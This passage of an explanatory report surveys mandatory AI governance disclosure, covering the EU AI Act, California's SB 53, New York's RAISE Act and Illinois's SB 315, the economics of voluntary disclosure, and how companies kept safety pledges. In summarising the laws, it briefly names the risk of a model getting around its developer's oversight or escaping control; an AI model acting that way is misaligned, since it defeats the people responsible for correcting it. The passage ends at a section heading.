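# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Governance Information by Developers and Deployers

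## What is AI governance disclosure, and who owes it to whom?

AI governance disclosure is information that a company or public body releases about how it manages the risks of the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. The recipients may be regulators, business customers, people affected by AI-assisted decisions, or the public. Until 2024, companies mostly disclosed this information voluntarily. Since then, the European Union and several US states have made some disclosures compulsory.

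Governance information is information about how an organisation assesses, controls and oversees the risks of its AI. Examples are a bank's rule that a human reviews every loan application the software rejects, and the name of the manager responsible for that rule. People also use the term "AI transparency" for watermarks on synthetic pictures and notices that a chatbot is a chatbot. These labels help people recognise what they are looking at, but they aren't governance information because they don't show what anyone did to prevent harm. States legislate on such labels too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, mentions a Utah law that requires some chatbots to identify themselves and a California law on watermarks.

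Governance disclosure includes summaries of training data, the material from which a model learns, because the choice of data is one source of risk. A lending model that learns from decades of skewed loan decisions, for example, will probably reproduce the skew. Bommasani and colleagues also list data acquisition among the areas where outsiders know too little, along with safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. These summaries are still a borderline case, since they describe what went into a model more than how its risks are managed, and copyright holders had their own reasons for wanting them.

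### Developers and deployers

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, a software vendor builds a credit-screening product on top of it, and a bank buys that product to screen loan applicants. The bank turns one applicant down.

A developer is a company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system, so the laboratory and the vendor are both developers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as the bank does. The EU AI Act calls developers "providers" and defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. If the bank had paid a contractor to build the screening tool and then run it under the bank's name, the bank would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

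"Deploy" can have a different meaning in American law. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold), defines it as making a model available to third parties. Under that definition, the laboratory deploys its model on release day, and the bank is not deploying the model by using it. From here on, "deployer" always has the European sense.

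The roles matter because each party knows different things. The laboratory knows what dangerous capabilities its testers found in the model, the vendor knows how accurately the product scored its test applicants, and only the bank knows how often its loan officers overrule the software. Laws differ in which parties they bind. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only the developers of models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put obligations on auditors and companies that supply computing power. Bommasani and colleagues describe Colorado's 2024 act as placing a duty of care on both developers and deployers. Frontier laws will give little help to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, because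 they concern catastrophes and the companies that might cause them.

### Documenting, reporting and publishing

"Must disclose" can mean must document, must report, or must publish. Documenting means making a record and keeping it. Reporting means giving information to a particular recipient on request, on a schedule, or after an event such as an accident. Publishing means putting information where anyone can read it.

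Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, contains all of them. The laboratory must keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models, can ask to see it. The laboratory must also give companies such as the vendor enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do before they build on it. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training, which is the only one of these documents the loan applicant can read.

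A duty to document reveals few of a company's secrets, but outsiders don't benefit from the record until an official asks for it, and that official needs to know it exists and have the staff to read it. The record becomes useful later, perhaps in an investigation or a lawsuit, because a file from the time is much harder to dispute than a recollection. Reporting gives the facts to someone who may have the power to act, though the public has to trust that person. Publication lets journalists, researchers and rival firms compare one company with another, but it also gives the company the strongest reason to write blandly.

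The duties can overlap within a single document. SB 53 allows a developer to redact trade secrets and some other information from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

### From model cards to statutes

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) did much to establish the modern practice of writing such documents. It proposed that every trained model come with a short document stating its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. It included two examples, one for a program that detected smiles in photographs and one for a program that scored comments for toxicity. The system card, a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, developed from this idea.

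Governments first sought AI governance disclosure through voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The order did not require them to tell the public, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

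At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and when those risks would become intolerable. CSIS counts 20 signatories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The review describes most risk management as still voluntary, and companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly.

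By then legislators were turning the promises into law. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the Seoul commitments, a proposal by Anthropic, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, assess and reduce its models' risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. The texts are similar partly because the state bills that became law were the ones that stayed close to what leading companies already did, while the more demanding SB 1047 failed.

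The main laws, with their dates, are these:

- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages: duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, while the duties for high-risk AI systems had two original dates, 2 August 2026 for systems in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and credit and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products, such as safety components, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to push both back.
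- Colorado's SB 24-205, the 2024 act on automated decisions about people, had a start date of 1 February 2026, which legislators postponed before it arrived.
- California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post summaries of their training data, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes.
- California's SB 53, also in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework (how they assess and manage catastrophic risk) and a transparency report with each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.
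- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, the date that The Paypers (November 2026) gives in *New York RAISE Act*.
- Illinois's SB 315, which The Paypers also dates to the start of 2027, follows the same pattern and, as CSIS points out, makes outside evaluation compulsory where California and New York leave it optional.

### No general duty in US federal law

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose AI governance information. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), found no single federal law aimed at the companies that develop the most capable systems. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it, unless the discovery involves a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or something covered by sector-specific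 rules.

Older, more general laws cover parts of the problem. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, banks have owed rejected credit applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a neural network screened the application.

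On 29 September 2026, the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

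Within weeks, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took a harder tone. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026) goes further and describes an announcement of 9 October as a binding requirement on every AI company, with no stated penalties.

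That last claim deserves caution because AiSeek is a news aggregator, and a requirement without a known penalty is weak. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story from 6 November, still reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and that Congress has declined to pass legislation restricting AI. In October, leading House Democrats asked five companies by letter to detail their security practices and report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. A general disclosure law would have made much of that letter unnecessary. Even if the October instruction binds companies, it concerns incidents and would not require them to disclose frameworks, test results or training data. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would go further, was in a House committee when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*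 (2026) recorded its status.

### What each recipient gets

Disclosure law is therefore a patchwork of European, state and older federal rules. The examples below include the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, although their start dates may change. "State frontier laws" means the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Business customer | Affected person |
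|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-management policy | Frontier AI framework, under state frontier laws | Fuller framework, from signatories of the EU Code of Practice | No general duty; can read the public version | No general duty |
| Test results | Summaries in California's transparency reports | EU technical documentation, on request | Accuracy and known limits, in the instructions for an EU high-risk system | No general duty |
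| Incidents | Anonymised annual summaries from California, beginning in 2027 | Critical safety incidents (state frontier laws); serious incidents (EU AI Act) | Notice when the developer corrects or recalls a faulty EU high-risk system | Notice of some personal-data breaches, in all 50 US states |
| Training data | Summaries under AB 2013 and the EU AI Act | EU technical documentation, on request | Type and origin of the data, for companies that build on a general-purpose model in the EU | No AI-specific duty |
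| Notices to affected people | No general duty | Copies in US lenders' files, which examiners can inspect | Information that helps to explain an EU high-risk system's output | Notice that an EU high-risk system is in use; reasons for a US credit refusal |
| Internal responsibilities | Internal governance practices, in California's frontier AI frameworks | Accountability arrangements for EU high-risk systems, on request | Developer's identity and contact details, for an EU high-risk system | No general duty |

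Regulators are entitled to the most information, though they have to ask for much of it. The public gets information mostly from model developers, and little of it concerns any particular use of the models. Business customers can bargain for information in addition to whatever the law grants them. A large bank can refuse to buy the screening product until the vendor hands over its test results, and can write a duty to report faults into the contract. The applicant has no contract with the vendor or the laboratory, so what she learns about the software depends almost entirely on what the law requires the bank to tell her.

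## Why compel disclosure, and has it worked in other industries?

Supporters of a law forcing AI companies to publish their safety records must answer an old objection from economics that such a law is unnecessary. If buyers care about safety, companies with good records will publish them voluntarily, and buyers will infer that companies that don't publish have worse records. Economists call this process "unravelling" because the companies with the best records disclose first, followed by the best of those that remain.

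### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to show why a seller would disclose quality voluntarily. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with a blank label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number. The result holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again and so has the most reason to mislead.

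*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who chooses which data about a product to show a customer. If the customer can tell when he is withholding something, her best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever he hides is very unfavourable. His best response is then to show her everything. Milgrom meant the model to cover regulated firms and their regulators too, so in principle it applies to an AI developer facing a state agency.

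Both arguments leave a role for law, because both assume that sellers tell the truth. Grossman argued that a duty to disclose would add very little once lying was banned.

A small example shows how much voluntary disclosure depends on its cost. Five firms sell AI systems with safety values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, measured as the price a fully informed customer would pay. Customers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they pay each of them the average value of the silent group. (Grossman's buyers assume the worst about silent firms, but using the average gives almost the same result.) All five firms start silent, and each discloses its value whenever it would gain by doing so.

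| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm | Who speaks next if disclosure is free | Who speaks next if disclosure costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 | 80 (keeps 65) and 100 (keeps 85) |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 (keeps 45) |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | Nobody: the firm at 40 would keep only 25 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody, and customers know its value anyway | Never reached |

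If disclosure is free, four of the five firms disclose, and others can infer the fifth firm's value from its silence. If disclosure costs 15, the firm worth 40 would keep only 25 by disclosing, so it stays silent along with the firm worth 20 and receives their average value of 30.

Now suppose a law requires both firms to disclose. Customers pay 20 and 40 instead of 30 and 30, so the law has moved 10 from the worse firm to the better one, and the two firms have spent a total of 30 on disclosure. That expense is worthwhile only if somebody behaves differently. A customer who can't accept a safety value of 20 now knows which firm to avoid. The firm at 20 also has a new reason to improve. Before it disclosed, raising its safety to 40 would have earned it nothing, because customers would have kept paying 30. Under the law, the same improvement raises its price by 20.

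### Where the argument breaks down

The theory of unravelling predicts more voluntary disclosure than actually happens. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory and evidence, treats this gap as a central puzzle, along with when governments should require disclosure and whether certifiers report accurately.

Cost is one reason firms may not disclose voluntarily, and it can be higher than it looks. Levin, Peck and Ye give the example of drug manufacturers, who spend heavily to certify that a new drug is safe and effective. Much of that money seems to go on proving the drug's quality to others, since manufacturers often skip the trials for a new use when they learn that an approved drug also treats another condition. An AI developer can post a document for almost nothing, but running tests that outsiders will believe is expensive. Disclosure can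 also hurt the developer, because rivals will study the results and plaintiffs may quote them.

Disclosures also have to be checkable. Grossman confined the argument to claims that anyone can easily verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and "our model is safe" is a similar claim. Grossman's answer for such cases was the warranty. A carmaker that can't prove its workmanship can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Warranties might work for a screening tool that misreads loan applications, but they work badly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and many of the victims would never have bought anything from it.

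Milgrom's argument works only if the customer knows that the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer ran. If a system card contains no result on whether the model helps people make biological weapons, the developer may have found something alarming or may never have tested for it. Because silence can have an innocent explanation, a firm with bad news can conceal it by saying nothing.

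Real people may not think the way the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could reveal or withhold private information and another had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence. The players who withheld information had, on average, predicted this correctly, so hiding bad news was a sensible strategy.

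The players were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback, so experience might correct this. A regular diner soon learns which restaurants to avoid, but a company that picks an AI supplier every few years, and never sees the tests the supplier didn't report, has much less to learn from.

Even perfectly suspicious buyers wouldn't protect bystanders. Suppose the safety values in the example measured harm to bystanders, and buyers didn't care about it. Every firm would then get the same price whether or not it disclosed, so the safest firm would gain nothing by disclosing, even if disclosure were free. The bank in the earlier example is the vendor's customer, so it can demand figures on how well the software predicts defaults, but it has less reason to pay for proof that the software treats applicants fairly. When a hospital shuts down because a criminal used a model to attack its computers,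 the people who rely on it have no dealings with the model's developer. Better-informed buyers and cheaper audits wouldn't fix this gap, though they could fix some of the others.

### How companies kept their voluntary promises

AI companies made public promises before any law bound them, so their record gives some idea of what happens without compulsion. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the original seven companies and nine that joined later. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

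The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The details fit the economic theory fairly well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, information that helps to sell them. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing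 information with the government.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company can score zero without having broken its word. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of what they did. Some had good reasons not to describe their security, and some hardly train models at all. Other scores are too high. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and related methods partly because those that make no pictures or audio got the points automatically. The scores also don't measure how much the companies would have done without the promises. Still, a public promise does little to hold a company to account if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it.

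The Seoul commitments were more specific. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That paper counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to publish, but the number depends on what qualifies as a framework. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks and six with nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

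In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company scored as much as 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and hardly any had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.

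The median of 18% is low, but the benchmark is deliberately demanding, and few would expect a young industry to match nuclear power. A more useful comparison is with the best existing practice among AI companies. A company that copied that practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. One reservation is that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

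The scores also measure only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained them.

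That case seems to belong to a wider pattern. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced each commitment through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so the first group makes up a little under half of all the changes. In the eight revisions that companies explained publicly, the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the changes and gave no hint of 30%. They failed to clearly mention 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how far a model speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

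Language models did most of the coding for this study. Zhu, who designed the coding scheme, settled disputed cases, and no second person checked the results independently. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, particularly the split between clear and partial mentions. The overall finding of weakening is more believable, since two other language models found much the same balance when they recoded a sample. It also matches the judgement of a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger levels. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and its reviewers largely share its worries, but anyone can check the panel's finding by comparing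 the old and new texts.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three explained revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but they do suggest that a legal duty to explain why a document changed won't necessarily tell readers what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change.

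### Disclosure as a source of evidence

Another argument for compulsion is that legislators need information to decide how strictly to regulate frontier models, and the companies hold most of it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, call this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose starting with a law that produces evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, officials check, and later laws draw on what the officials learn.

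In the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Bommasani and colleagues use history to argue that the period in which a government can easily change a technology's course may end before the harm is obvious. One of their cases is the early internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were already writing about how hard it was to secure computer systems. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them. Many of the underlying weaknesses remained even after that, because too much already depended on the original design.

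Bommasani and colleagues' other cases concern companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer, and weaker federal rules overrode state efforts to act. Energy companies had internal projections of climate damage that could have informed policy much earlier. Bommasani's team says it isn't accusing AI companies of the same motives.

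The history shows that companies can hold evidence that matters to everyone else, and that delay in disclosing it can do great harm. It is weaker evidence that mandatory self-reporting would solve the problem. Tobacco companies kept quiet and also fought other people's research, and if they had been required to publish an annual document about health risks, they might well have published a soothing one. The cases therefore support independent testing and access for researchers, which the California report also recommends, at least as much as they support self-reporting.

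Another weakness of the evidence argument is that it sets no end point for gathering evidence, so a legislature can always say it needs one more year of reports. The argument would be more convincing if a law stated in advance which findings would lead to stricter or lighter rules.

### Pollution, restaurants, surgeons and mines

Wang and colleagues note that AI rules are too new to show whether compulsion works better than voluntary promises. Other industries have had disclosure laws for decades, and researchers have had good opportunities to measure the effects of some of them.

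Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory. The law sets no limit on releases, but companies reported large reductions over the following decade. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that polluters' share prices fell when the first figures came out, which suggests that the figures gave investors new information.

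Supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory, but it is a poor test of whether disclosure works. Factories often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so reported releases can fall just because the estimation method changed. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the law, and other environmental rules were tightening at the same time. Some of the improvement was probably real, but it is much harder to say how much of it came from disclosure.

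Restaurant hygiene grades offered a cleaner test. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows the letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with other parts of California before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. For years this was about the best evidence that disclosure could improve public health.

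Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the hospital figures with more data and no longer found a health benefit. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles was bound to fall once the outbreak ended, and it also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner in ways that inspectors reward, but better inspection scores don't necessarily mean less illness.

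Heart surgery shows how disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national records of elderly patients to compare the two states with the rest of the country. Some patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but the evidence indicated that surgeons and hospitals also avoided the sickest patients, who were most likely to raise their death rates. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see things about a patient that no adjustment captures. On balance, spending rose and sicker patients fared worse, at least in the short run.

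An AI developer could respond similarly. If the public judges developers by how many dangerous capabilities their tests reveal, the easiest way for a developer to look safer is to run fewer tests.

Of these four cases, mine safety gives the best reason to think that disclosure itself prevented harm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners that report to the US financial regulator include their safety violations in their financial reports. The safety regulator already published the same records online, so the law revealed nothing new but put the records where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the affected mines with mines whose owners didn't file such reports. Violations and injuries fell at the affected mines. Output per worker also fell slightly, as one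 would expect if the owners were spending more effort on safety. The two groups of mines weren't identical, though, because companies chose whether to be listed.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) argues that mandatory disclosure usually fails. People don't read documents such as loan papers, medical consent forms and terms of service, often wouldn't understand them if they did, and face too many to give any one much attention. Legislators keep requiring more disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, but it can take the place of rules that would work better.

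This criticism applies most to notices written for ordinary people. A notice that a bank uses AI could easily become another paragraph that nobody reads. The criticism applies less to a frontier AI framework, whose readers include regulators, journalists and people who study such documents for a living.

Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), and try to explain why some disclosure laws succeed. They argue that users have to factor the information into decisions they already make, and companies have to notice how users react and change what they do. Restaurant hygiene grades fit this description well. Diners see the grade at the door while choosing where to eat, and owners notice when they lose customers and know how to fix the problem by cleaning the kitchen.

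Business customers are most like the diner. A bank choosing between vendors has a procurement team and can buy elsewhere, and the vendor will notice if it does. The rejected loan applicant is in a much weaker position because she is notified after the decision. She may use the stated reasons to correct an error or improve her next application, but she has little power to make the vendor change its software.

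Developers seem to pay some attention to outside judgement. Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 answered its survey, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had once been almost no interest. Developers also know how to improve their written commitments, because competitors have already made stronger ones. But readers can't easily compare the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of explanation to put twelve of them on a common scale, and a procurement team is unlikely to repeat that work.

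Mine injuries and hospital deaths are common enough to compare from one year to the next. The largest difference between these older industries and frontier AI is that the catastrophes frontier laws are meant to prevent are too rare for such comparisons. Frameworks and transparency reports therefore describe precautions, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that those precautions worked. Incident reports are more like mine-safety records because they cover events that happened, but a company that monitors its models less closely will have fewer events to report.

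## What must developers of frontier models publish or file?

California, New York and Illinois make developers describe their precautions in two public documents and a few confidential filings. The three states require nearly the same contents because New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California's SB 53. The EU requires more technical detail, most of which only officials see.

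### Who the state laws cover

The three acts apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Performing 10^26 operations would take about nine and a half months on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

The total includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. A laboratory that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, although neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

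The bank in the earlier example probably wouldn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the laboratory's model on its own loan files. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) depend on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits that phrase, so the bank's status under that act is less certain.

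Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. The amendment adopted the same computing and revenue thresholds as California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so an oil company that trained a frontier model could qualify immediately. A young laboratory with a powerful model but few customers would not qualify unless a big company controlled it.

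Smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They don't have to write a framework or publish any test results. The main civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers, so a small developer risks less by ignoring its duties.

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research.

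Outsiders may struggle to tell which companies these definitions cover, because no state requires a developer to publish how much computing power it used. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer meets them.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, put it on its website and comply with it. Under SB 53, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

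1. Building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
2. Setting and applying the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The developer can use several tiers.
3. Applying mitigations based on those assessments, such as filters that block questions about pathogens.
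4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and check how well the mitigations work.
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a model has to change before it needs a new transparency report.
7. Protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff.
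8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Setting up internal governance to make sure that people carry out these processes.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 leaves most of the important choices to developers. It sets no capability threshold, names no standard and doesn't require developers to hire outside testers. A company could apparently meet the law's requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses any.

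New York may be a little stricter than California. The ten matters are almost word for word the same in both laws, and Wiley describes the RAISE Act as using the same language as California's. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" those matters, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York officials could use their law's wording to reject a vague framework, though nobody will know whether they intend to until the act takes effect.

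The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a promise to delay a dangerous release becomes enforceable. A careful lawyer will therefore prefer to say that the company "may consider" a delay, which commits it to almost nothing. Companies may weaken their commitments even without this incentive, since Zhu often found them doing so.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

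Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to publish a framework covering the same ten matters, but the duty starts later, on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

### The transparency report

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a transparency report covers one. The developer must publish the report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties.

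Every frontier developer, large or small, must include seven facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Most of this is ordinary product information, and developers would probably have published much of it anyway. Large developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

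SB 53 does not clearly rule out a very short summary. A company might write that it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and found the risk below its threshold, without giving the questions, the scores or the time its testers spent. A materially false or misleading statement would still be illegal.

The framework and the report are more useful together, because outsiders who read only the report usually can't tell whether a test is missing. If the framework promises to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a reader can look for that test in the report and ask about it if it's missing. This works only when the framework names its tests, which gives a developer another reason to keep it vague.

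The reports also cover only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models. A developer can therefore leave out what it knows about racial bias, invented facts or emotional dependence.

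Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as releasing it, which is sensible, because otherwise the transparency report would be due before the evaluator had finished. Internal use doesn't count either, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own engineers never has to publish a report on it.

Illinois also requires the four summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect and compare them, but the act doesn't specify a format, so two companies could choose incompatible ones.

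The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is not entirely clear. SB 315 gives no separate date for them, so the duty seems to begin with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower obligations as starting then. During 2027, a large developer would also have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. California already requires almost the same report, so the uncertainty mostly concerns the machine-readable format.

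### What only the state receives

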